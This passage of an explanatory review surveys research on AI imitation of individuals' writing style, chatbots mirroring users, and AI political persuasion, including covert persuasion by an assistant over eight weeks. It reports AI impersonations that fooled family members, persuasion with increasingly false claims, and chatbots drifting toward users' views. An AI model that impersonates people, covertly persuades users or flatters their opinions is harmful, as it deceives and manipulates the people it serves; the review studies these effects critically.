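Two books are a lot of text compared with what most people write. Chakrabarty and colleagues give 50,000 to 80,000 words as typical for a book, so two come to at least 100,000. The Enron emails in Wang and colleagues' study of everyday authors averaged about 310 words, so it would take more than 300 of them to match two short books. Tom's emails are closer to 30 words, so he would need over 3,000. His emails are also less uniform than a novel, because nobody has edited them and he writes differently to the council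 and to his brother.

Famous authors have another advantage because their books were probably in the model's original training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on an author's books can make a model reproduce long verbatim passages it learned in its original training. The researchers' checks may therefore partly explain the absence of copying in the contest. Fine-tuning might also bring back what a model had already learned about Atwood's style, whereas it had learned nothing about Tom's.

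Two studies of ordinary people nevertheless suggest that the method can work, whether it is used honestly or to deceive. In *IMPersona* (2025), 114 people judged imitations of 12 individuals. The best fine-tuned model, which also had a memory of facts about the person, passed as that person 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best prompted model. Training on only 500 examples could be enough to beat the prompted models. The imitations sometimes fooled even family members. The memory makes the result harder to interpret, because a correct personal detail, such as a cousin's name, can convince people whatever the message's style.

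*Panza* (2024) reports an experiment with models fine-tuned on people's own emails, in one version on just 75 of them, which most office workers could find in an afternoon. Readers found 24% of genuine emails suspicious, compared with 64% of emails written by a model without fine-tuning. On average, they found the fine-tuned models' emails credible less often than genuine ones, but far more often than the untuned model's. Each person contributed only 20 test emails, divided among four conditions, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

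More text doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) trained adapters to turn AI-edited paragraphs back into one academic's style. The training data was 414 paragraphs from about 36 scientific papers, which at roughly 290 words per paragraph is as much text as two novels. Training took 10 to 68 minutes on a laptop, depending on the size of the model.

The adapters removed many AI mannerisms, such as "utilize" for "use", but recovered little of the academic's style. A program trained to tell the academic's paragraphs from AI versions gave the rewritten paragraphs a 0.51–0.53 probability of being the academic's, barely above chance. A second measure, based on features such as sentence length and commas, showed almost no improvement. This is weaker evidence because the measure depended mostly on paragraph length, which the rewriting barely changed.

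Several differences may explain why novelists' books worked so much better. The models in Chakravorty's study were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and they were rewriting finished paragraphs, which leaves less room for style than writing new ones. The papers also had co-authors, and scientific prose is fairly uniform. Without a comparison with prompting, it is hard to say how much the adapters added.

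*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning a model for each author with using a prompt containing five samples, on three of LaMP's short writing tasks. With one eight-billion-weight model, fine-tuning gave an average ROUGE-1 score of 0.321, compared with 0.271 for the prompt. Most of the gain came from paper titles and tweets, and headlines improved little.

They also developed a method that estimates how fine-tuning would change the model's next-word probabilities and applies that change directly, without changing the weights. Its ROUGE score was 0.335 with all of an author's text, 0.309 with half and 0.288 with a quarter. More text therefore seems to help when little is available. This is compatible with the novelists' results if the benefit levels off before two books, though ROUGE scores reflect shared subject matter as well as style.

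### Learning the style without the subject

Subject matter is a bigger problem for fine-tuning than for prompting. If most of Tom's texts are about caravans, an adapter trained on them may make the model mention caravans in an email about the library. Wang and colleagues developed EDITORS, a three-step method designed to prevent this.

1. A model rewrites the author's passages as plain statements of what they say. The researchers train a first adapter on these statements, which contain the author's subjects but little of the style.
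2. They analyse this adapter to find the directions it responds to most. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a particular combination of those numbers.
3. They remove these directions from the activations and train a second adapter on the author's real passages. With the subject harder to use, the second adapter has to rely more on style.

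Removing a direction v from an activation x gives x − (v · x)v, where v is a vector of length 1. For example, if x is (5, 5, 2) and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), their dot product is 7. Subtracting 7v, or (4.2, 5.6, 0), from x leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of this result with v is 0, so nothing in that direction remains.

Wang and colleagues had models write passages with specified content in the style of 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. Six authorship attribution programs judged the style, and two language models judged whether the content was right. All scores below run from 0 to 100.

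| Method | Style similarity | Requested content kept | Overlap with training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

EDITORS does better than ordinary fine-tuning on all three measures. When Wang and colleagues started the second adapter from one already trained on the author's original passages, style similarity hardly changed, but overlap with the training texts rose to 45.6 and the content score fell to 39.2. A model can therefore score high on style while copying a lot from its training texts.

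For everyday use, the content scores matter most. Prompted GPT-4 almost always wrote about what it was supposed to, while both fine-tuned models often didn't. A novelist might accept that in a first draft, but Tom's email to the council has to give the right day, even if it doesn't sound much like him.

The style scores need some caution too, because four of the six attribution programs used EDITORS, although the other two ranked the methods in the same order. The main tests also used published books. The best evidence that the approach could suit ordinary writers comes from attribution, where it raised one model's accuracy at recognising 50 bloggers from 65% to 84%. A model can evidently recognise a blogger's habits, but reproducing them is harder.

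### How much of an adapter is personal

Giving each person a separate adapter is practical for one academic with a laptop, but less so for a company with a hundred million users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examines a common setup in which each person's adapter has 4.19 million numbers, 64 times as many as one of the rank-8 adapters described above.

Much of what an adapter learns from one person's texts is not specific to that person. Part of it is how to do the task. Sui and colleagues looked for directions shared by the adapters of one group of users. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of the number available, accounted for 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions accounted for less than 1%. This fits the earlier result from LaMP's email subject lines, where even a stranger's email improved the output a lot.

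Sui and colleagues built a shared collection of adapter parts, which a program combines according to the user's history and the current request. Only eight trained numbers per user remain private. On six LaMP tasks, this method did better than a private adapter for each user, and it kept an advantage when users had little history. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) explores another way to avoid training for each user, by having one shared network generate everyone's adapters.

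LaMP scores systems on predicting the correct star rating or writing a headline with the right words, so these results don't show that eight numbers can capture a writing style. The numbers might not need to capture common habits, such as skipping capital letters, because a shared part of the system could store that habit once for the millions of people who have it. It is harder to see where the system would store Tom's habit of ending a review with his star rating and a reason that starts with "cos".

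## A chatbot that copies the style of the person it talks to

The techniques that help a model imitate Tom's writing can also help a chatbot mirror his style when it talks to him. It might drop its capitals, keep its sentences short and sign off with "cheers". The aim is to make Tom like the chatbot more and so become easier to persuade. The idea comes from research on human conversation, where people often match each other's language and sometimes get on better when they do. There is little evidence that it works for chatbots. Mirroring made people like a chatbot more in some experiments and less in others, and two experiments that measured opinions found no gain in persuasion.

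### Why matching might persuade

Communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and other researchers developed, describes how people adjust their language to whoever they are talking to. They can converge, moving towards the other person's style, or diverge, stressing the difference. People may converge to win approval, feel closer or make themselves understood. Nadia converges if she drops her usual "hope you're well!" when she writes to Tom.

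People sometimes match each other's wording without any motive, because hearing a phrase makes them more likely to use it. *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, describes a telephone study of this effect. People asked "What time does your shop close?" tended to answer "5 o'clock", while those asked "At what time does your shop close?" tended to answer "At 5 o'clock".

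Strangers also match each other's style in writing. Ananthasubramaniam, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed 2.3 million two-person Reddit conversations in *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities*. Comments with more function words got replies with more function words, and formal comments got more formal replies, even after the researchers allowed for length and for differences between forums. People matched function words more when they replied quickly, and formality more when they replied slowly. This suggests that matching function words is mostly automatic, while matching formality is more deliberate.

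Matching could help a persuader in several ways. Tom may trust someone who writes as he does. He may also find the message easier to read, and *Mimicry is Presidential* (Romero, Swaab and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which people judged statements to be more truthful when they were easy to process. Matching can also show that someone has paid attention. McMahon cites a study in which waitresses got bigger tips when they repeated customers' orders exactly than when they paraphrased them.

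But matching can also look deferential, because people tend to adapt to those with more status. Romero and colleagues mention a study of the talk-show host Larry King, who adapted his voice to high-status guests, while lower-status guests adapted theirs to his.

The link between matching and rapport is also inconsistent. Studies have found more matching in stable relationships and in successful hostage negotiations, but McMahon also cites three experiments in which matching had no significant correlation with how positively people rated a conversation. In a study of couples, more matching went with more positive emotion when they discussed one partner's own problem, but with less positive emotion when they discussed a problem in the relationship. Two people having a furious argument can match each other very well, so matching may mostly be a sign that people are engaged with each other.

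### How to score a match

The usual measure is language style matching (LSM), which compares how often two people use the same kinds of function word. For one category, such as articles, the formula is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

Here a and b are the percentages of each person's words that belong to the category. If articles make up 6% of Nadia's words and 4% of Tom's, the score is 1 − 2/10.0001, or about 0.80. Identical percentages score 1. The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero when neither person uses the category. Researchers usually average the scores for about nine categories.

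A high score doesn't show that anyone has adapted, because two strangers who have always used articles equally often would score 1 for articles in their first conversation. The score is also unstable for short messages. If Tom writes ten words including one "the", and the chatbot replies with ten words and no article, they score 0 for articles. A single "a" in the ten-word reply would raise the score to 1.

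### What happened on Reddit and in presidential debates

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, looked for signs of successful persuasion on r/ChangeMyView. They compared 3,456 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had earned a delta, which marks a reply that changed the poster's view. The researchers chose pairs with similar vocabulary so that the arguments would be roughly alike.

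The winning replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the original post than the losing replies did, but a larger proportion of their stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). On new pairs, a program that used only measures of overlap with the post picked the winner 65% of the time, compared with about 60% for a program that used only length.

It is plausible that a persuader should bring new ideas. If Tom posts that the library should close at five because nobody goes in the evening, a reply about night shifts and homework tells him more than one that keeps repeating "library" and "evening". It is less clear that the persuader should express those ideas in the poster's own style.

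The finding that winning replies share more stopwords with the post is much less reliable. Winning replies tended to be longer, so Tan and colleagues also cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The result for content words held, but the result for stopwords reversed, with winning replies now sharing fewer of them with the post. Cutting a reply also removes part of its argument, so this doesn't prove that length explained the original result, but I wouldn't base any advice on a finding that changes direction. The overlap measures also record only whether a word appears in both texts, not how often each person uses it.

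Romero and colleagues studied US presidential debates from 1976 to 2012. For eight kinds of function word, they counted how often a candidate used one straight after the previous speaker had. They then shuffled the candidate's turns 10,000 times to see how often this would happen by chance. A candidate who says "the" in every answer therefore gets no credit for matching. (The paper prints the subtraction in its score the wrong way round, but the score correlates positively with ordinary LSM, so this is probably just a slip in the write-up.)

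Candidates who matched more than chance gained an average of 0.81 points in the polls after a debate, and those who matched less lost 0.73. The link remained when the researchers compared each candidate's own debates with one another, so lasting traits such as charisma or good looks can't fully explain it.

Neither study shows that matching persuades people, because nobody assigned the speakers a style at random. A challenger who reads Tom's post carefully may pick up his phrasing and also spot the weak point in his argument, and spotting the weak point could be what earns the delta. Tan and colleagues say they don't claim their findings are causal. In a debate, a candidate who answers the question directly will probably reuse some of its grammar, and voters may simply like direct answers. The polls also covered days or weeks in which other news could have affected the results.

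The debate result also comes from an audience. Voters watched a candidate match someone else's style, which is closer to reading an argument on a forum than to chatting privately with a bot that copies your own.

Romero and colleagues followed this with an experiment, which they describe as showing a causal effect. Seventy people each read one of two transcripts of simulated job negotiations. The candidate did more of the style matching in one transcript, and the recruiter did more in the other. Readers then rated who had done better, on a scale from 1 (the candidate) to 5 (the recruiter). The average rating was 2.00 when the candidate did more of the matching and 2.59 when the recruiter did.

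The researchers chose transcripts with equally good outcomes for both sides and similar amounts of emotional language. But the two transcripts were real conversations between different people, so they also differed in many other ways. Random assignment shows that the choice of transcript affected the ratings, but can't show which feature was responsible. Readers also favoured the candidate in both cases, even when the recruiter did more of the matching. A better experiment would have used many transcripts, or edited one transcript so that only the function words changed.

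### Chatbots match people without being asked

Language models tend to drift towards a user's style without being told to. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) gave 16 open models the start of conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues. The models then wrote one speaker's remaining turns. The researchers compared each turn with the human speaker's original turn and with a random line from the same collection.

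In 44 of 48 combinations of model and collection, the models matched the other speaker's function words better than random lines did. Compared with the human's replies, theirs reused more of the previous speaker's words in 79% of combinations and matched the length of the previous turn more closely in 63%.

Models trained further to be chat assistants usually matched style less, partly because they have a strong style of their own. For example, the largest chat version of Google's Gemma 3 used more conjunctions than people did. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models match style because they learn from documents that mostly keep to one style, so continuing in the same style is a good prediction. That would produce matching without any of the social motives in accommodation theory.

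These were existing conversations, and the largest model had 70 billion weights, so the amount of drift may differ in today's commercial assistants. But drift does occur in real use. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who used AI for emotional support, one person opened with "lol thank you" and the reply began with "LOL". Other people's chatbots called them "mate" or "brother". Users had asked for some of this by telling the AI how they wanted it to talk.

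People seem to copy a chatbot's style less than it copies theirs. *Mind the Style* (2026) found little sign that users adopted a chatbot's style during short navigation tasks, whether in message length, positive vocabulary or style embeddings.

This drift complicates experiments on mirroring, because a chatbot will probably match its user's style a little even without being told to. While preparing the debates for the thesis, McMahon noticed that ChatGPT already seemed to match users to some extent, which made it harder to get the chatbot to mismatch them.

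### When adapting made a chatbot seem less adaptive

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested mirroring with 162 American adults, who each chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami. For half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal" throughout. For the other half, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and added a style instruction based on the result to the prompt, such as to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone.

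People were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot than with the fixed one, by 0.35 standard deviations, and found it less personal and less humanlike. They even thought it adapted less to the way they talked, rating it 3.74 out of 5 for this, compared with 4.14 for the fixed chatbot. They also reported less rapport and trust, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

Brandt and Wang's explanation is that the adaptive chatbot seemed incoherent. If Tom sends "lol yeah" and then a long, careful message about his mother's illness, a chatbot that adjusts at every turn might be chummy in one reply and formal in the next. A friend would change tone too, but would still sound like the same person. People may notice that the chatbot's style keeps changing without realising that it is copying their own.

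That explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and didn't test it directly. Their survey asked whether the chatbot's style had been consistent. The answers would have helped check this, but the paper doesn't report them. The extra instructions may instead have made the replies worse, especially as the chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving some users a chatbot whose style changed just as often but followed somebody else's messages.

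The experiment was also a weak test of matching, because the two chatbots had similar average LSM scores. Matching declined during conversations with the fixed chatbot and stayed steadier with the adaptive one, but the overall difference was not significant. A general instruction to be casual captures very little of how Tom writes. A chatbot with a stable profile of his style, drawn from his old emails, could match him more closely and stay consistent, but this experiment provides little evidence of how he would react to one.

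The researchers also didn't try to persuade anyone. They measured how people felt about a single ten-minute chat, so we can't tell from the results whether the adaptive chatbot would have persuaded more or fewer people.

### Copying a personality

Other experiments, in which chatbots copied people's personalities, got more favourable results. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, gave 100 people a questionnaire on five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Each person then had two conversations with GPT-4.1, which took on their own personality profile in one and the exact opposite profile in the other. Afterwards they answered six questions, such as whether they felt similar to the chatbot and would chat with it again.

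Sixty-four percent of participants felt closer to the chatbot with their own personality than to the one with the opposite personality, and the average difference was 0.57 standard deviations. But the mirroring chatbot also sent more positive messages and fewer negative ones, probably because most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, and reversing that makes a chatbot unpleasant. Some participants may just have preferred the nicer chatbot. A fairer test would have compared each person's own profile with another participant's instead of with its reverse.

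An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how much a chatbot's pleasantness can matter. On a scale from −2 to 2, people's closeness to a calm chatbot averaged 0.61, compared with −0.20 for an anxious one. But more anxious people felt closer to the anxious chatbot than less anxious people did, so similarity seems to have had some effect too.

Personality mirroring also changes content, not just style. In another of the experiments, the extroverted chatbot favoured words like "adventure" and "climbing", while the introverted one favoured "quiet" and "reading". An introvert who liked the second chatbot might have been responding to the activities it mentioned rather than its style.

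*Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that did measure opinions. The researchers had 1,000 people in the UK talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. They randomly assigned the chatbot an extroverted or introverted personality and a position for or against a proposal on that topic.

Matching the chatbot's personality to the person's made no significant difference to how far their opinion moved. Opinions shifted towards the chatbot's view by about 0.20 points on a five-point scale, whether the chatbot was extroverted or introverted. Matching didn't reliably make people like the chatbot either. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, and found it less competent and less warm. Eder and colleagues suggest that a conversation may be hard to keep going when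 both sides are reserved.

Sharing someone's opinion affected the ratings much more than copying their style did. People rated a chatbot as more trustworthy and more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions changed more after they talked to one that disagreed. This is partly because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move towards its view. Still, it is another case where ratings didn't match influence, so people liking a chatbot that mirrors them doesn't mean that it must persuade them.

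On persuasion, I would give this experiment more weight than the one by Castiello and colleagues, because it measured opinions and had ten times as many participants. But it matched people on only one trait, and only roughly, so a chatbot that copied the way someone writes could have a different effect.

### Matching style in a debate

McMahon's thesis comes closer to testing that. Twenty people, mostly students and other peers, each had six short debates with GPT-4o-mini on statements such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". The chatbot generally argued against the participant's view. It was meant to match the participant's style in three debates and differ from it in the other three. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after each debate.

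On average, opinions moved 5.7 points towards the matching chatbot and 7.2 points towards the mismatching one. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.97). Participants trusted the matching chatbot slightly more, at 3.1 out of 5 compared with 2.8, but that difference wasn't significant either. With 20 people, the experiment could have missed a real effect in either direction, so it is best to treat it as a pilot.

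Two of the other ratings differed significantly. Participants found the matching chatbot's arguments easier to understand and its debates less mentally demanding, which fits the idea that familiar language is easier to process. But McMahon compared the chatbots on 11 ratings without adjusting for the number of tests, and the evidence for both differences was only moderately strong (p of about 0.03), so the results need repeating.

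There is also some evidence against the idea that mirroring persuades by building trust. In the debates where the chatbot matched the person's style, people who trusted it more tended to change their opinions less. I wouldn't read much into this, because it is a correlation among 20 people.

The style changes affected the arguments too. McMahon told the matching chatbot to reuse participants' topic words, which may have left it less room to say anything new. On r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, the replies that changed people's views brought in different content words. The mismatching chatbot could play an analyst who stuck to facts and evidence, or a policy adviser who discussed effects on society, which may have made its case sound more expert. Weaker arguments could therefore have cancelled out any benefit from matching.

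The prompts didn't control style very precisely either. McMahon asked for LSM scores of 0.80 in the matching debates and 0.25 in the others, but the actual averages were 0.58 and 0.52. The chatbots differed much more in how many of the participant's words they repeated.

A stronger test would keep the argument fixed. Researchers could write one case for keeping the library open until nine, then have a model reword it in Tom's style for Tom and in Nadia's style for Nadia. Other participants would get the same case in a stranger's style. The researchers would need to check that the rewording had not added or removed any reasons. They would also need hundreds of participants, because the effect of style alone is likely to be small.

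## Tailoring arguments to the reader: the large persuasion experiments

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested tailoring the content of messages to the reader and seldom tried to copy anyone's writing style, so the results bear on style personalisation only indirectly. So far, they suggest that fitting a message to a person makes it only a little more persuasive. They also suggest that persuasion depends mostly on the number of factual claims a model makes, which can easily change when the model copies someone's style.

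### What moved opinions in 91,000 conversations

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Across three experiments, 42,357 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political statements. Some took part more than once, so the paper reports 76,977 participants. They rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which the model argued for a position chosen in advance. People could stop after two turns and still get paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

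The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they put the person's initial rating and written explanation of it into the prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about the person, such as age, party and political knowledge. In the third, a separate model, called a reward model, predicted how far each of 12 or 20 candidate replies would move the person's opinion, and the chatbot sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

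On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The table compares this with other changes to the chatbot.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |

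Telling the chatbot to give facts made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that post-training (any training after a model's initial training) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. On average, the reward model made open models about a third more persuasive, but commercial models, which companies had already refined, only about 6% more. The 5% gain from personalisation is therefore far smaller than the best result from post-training, but close to the average gain for commercial models.

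The researchers also fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Such a model should pick up the tone of those conversations as well as their arguments, so copying a persuasive tone doesn't seem to be an easy way to make a model more persuasive. But the models were imitating other chatbots rather than the person they were talking to, so the result only hints at what copying a reader's own style would do.

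The written explanations in the prompts were also small samples of each person's writing. The models may have matched that person's style a little, since chatbots tend to do so without being asked. If they did, the 0.43 points include any effect of that matching.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight prompts, each with a different persuasion strategy, and the one that asked for facts worked best. Two others did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These were deep canvassing, which means drawing out the person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which means tying the position to values the person already holds. Both require close attention to the individual, and human campaigners have had some success with them, but these models were more persuasive when prompted to give facts.

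The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and called the total its information density. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, though with so few prompts it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The claims may not fully explain the increase, because the prompt that asked for facts may also have changed the length of the replies or how confident the model sounded.

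Extra claims made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. Telling one Llama model to make things up increased its share of false claims by 2.5 percentage points without making it more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce more evidence runs out of good evidence.

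Someone who wanted the strongest effect would combine all the methods that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Conversations using these combinations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

### Did knowing the reader help?

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared customised and generic messages directly. One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and another, with 1,819, was about whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. In both, GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. To write the customised messages, it used the person's answers to questions on subjects such as age, religion, income, occupation and party, and was told not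 to mention them. It wrote the generic messages without this information.

Successful messages, whether customised or generic, moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the customised ones did no better. Each group had only about 320 people, but the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points. A benefit of 0.43 points, like the one in the *Science* paper, would have been too small to detect reliably, so the two results are compatible.

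Argyle and colleagues also checked how the messages differed. When they turned the full texts into embeddings, the customised and generic messages formed separate clusters. When they had a model reduce each message to one sentence stating its main argument, the clusters largely overlapped, so GPT-4 had apparently changed the presentation more than the core argument.

This may mean that the experiment was a weak test of content tailoring, because the model barely tailored the main argument. It may also be mild evidence that presentation matters little, since changing it didn't make the messages more persuasive. But a one-sentence summary leaves out the examples and supporting reasons, which may have differed. GPT-4 also fitted the presentation to someone's age and job, which is very different from fitting it to how they write.

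*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to contradict this. In the experiment, 900 Americans debated another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

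When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of greater agreement were 81.2% higher than with human opponents who lacked them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. When it didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher than with those humans, a difference that could be chance. Humans gained nothing detectable from the facts, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with facts about its opponent and GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant (p = 0.04), but they corrected a calculation error in September 2026. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 gained from its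 opponent's data. The 81.2% figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4.

### Why the designs might give different answers

After the correction, the results disagree much less. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and a wide interval that just includes zero is consistent with a small benefit plus some chance variation. A real difference is still possible, and the study designs could explain it.

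Tailoring might work best in short messages, while in long ones a large supply of facts might replace it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument could have mattered a lot. Suppose a model is asked to convince a father of two that the library should stay open until nine. If it can make only one point, knowing that he has children helps it choose to mention homework. A model that makes 25 points will probably mention homework anyway. None of these experiments varied tailoring and message length together, so this remains a guess. It also doesn't explain why the customised messages failed in the study by Argyle and colleagues, where each person read only one message.

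In a live conversation, the "generic" chatbot can also use what the person says about themselves. If Tom replies that he works nights, the model can tailor its arguments to that without having a profile of him. This would shrink the measured benefit of personalisation in the *Science* experiments, because both groups received some personalisation.

In the debates, the researchers also assigned people a side at random, so some had to argue for a view they didn't hold. People can talk themselves into a position while defending it, and on average participants moved towards their assigned side in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with access to their personal data. In the other studies, people only had to respond to the model or read what it wrote.

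Topics may also have mattered. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat humans on questions where opinions were weak or moderate, but did not significantly beat them where opinions were strong. Immigration and politics in the classroom are among the more divisive subjects in America. The evidence is weak, because splitting the debates by topic left small groups.

Personal data can also make a chatbot shift further towards a user's views. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a statement or discuss a controversial topic with a standard or personalised chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' positions shifted towards the users' views. Personalisation increased both shifts. Anyone who gives a chatbot a user's profile for persuasion may therefore need to stop it from using the profile to agree with the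 user.

None of these experiments suggests that the personal data worked through style. Salvi and colleagues compared features such as pronouns, tone and reading difficulty, and found almost no difference between debates with and without the data. They suspect that GPT-4 chose different issues to raise when it had the data. Its style was easy to spot, and participants recognised it as an AI in about three out of four debates, but it still persuaded them.

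### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives the best evidence so far of how persuasive a model can be without imitating anyone's writing style. In its experiments on political opinions, people talked with either an AI or a human who had a strong incentive to win. The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and been paid for about eight hours of preparation.

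The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly.

| | Words per message | Claims per conversation | Advantage over coached debaters |
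|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | about 37 | 4.1 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | about 12 | 0.0 points |

People rated the restricted AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human, but 11.8 points lower for the strength of its arguments. Someone who mirrors a reader's style to persuade them could therefore lose more than they gain. Tom, for example, writes in sentences of about five words and stops early. A chatbot that copied his brevity might sound much more like him but leave out most of the claims that would have persuaded him. The experiment changed length and delay together, so we can't tell how much of the drop in argument ratings came from length alone.

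One analysis comes closer to testing the effect of manner. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid humans tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers. Claude was more persuasive, and its wording suggested that this might be because it expressed more conviction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this explanation on its own conversations and found little support. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the humans did. Adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its advantage, but adjusting for the number of claims removed most of it.

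That is a correlation, and it covers only a few kinds of word, so it doesn't rule out an effect of style. The persuaders were also all strangers, and the paper notes that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. That would matter a great deal if a model wrote to Tom as Margaret Okafor.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero.

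*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53). This average does little to contradict the AI's victory, because it is weak evidence of what a current model can do in a long chat. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single message instead of a conversation. The results also varied widely between studies.

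The meta-analysis is even less informative about tailoring because only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalisation, and that one came from the debates by Salvi and colleagues.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

All of these experiments paid people to discuss or read about a topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and 3,160 American voters used it. People who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. After users had four weeks to get used to the assistant, it began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted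 naturally into the conversation.

After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shift was about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Another group used the ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

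The main obstacle was finding a chance to bring up basic income. Participants in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, but the subject never came up for 40% of participants, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more opportunities. Assuming those participants didn't change at all, the average effect on the rest was still only about 0.06 standard deviations, so lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. A passing remark seems to have much less effect than a whole conversation on the subject.

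The comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In the *Science* experiments, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

Copying Tom's style wouldn't give an assistant more chances to mention basic income, though it might make each mention less noticeable. Someone who emails Tom or posts on his neighbourhood forum doesn't have to wait for a chance, because they can choose the subject.

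### Adapting to a heartbeat

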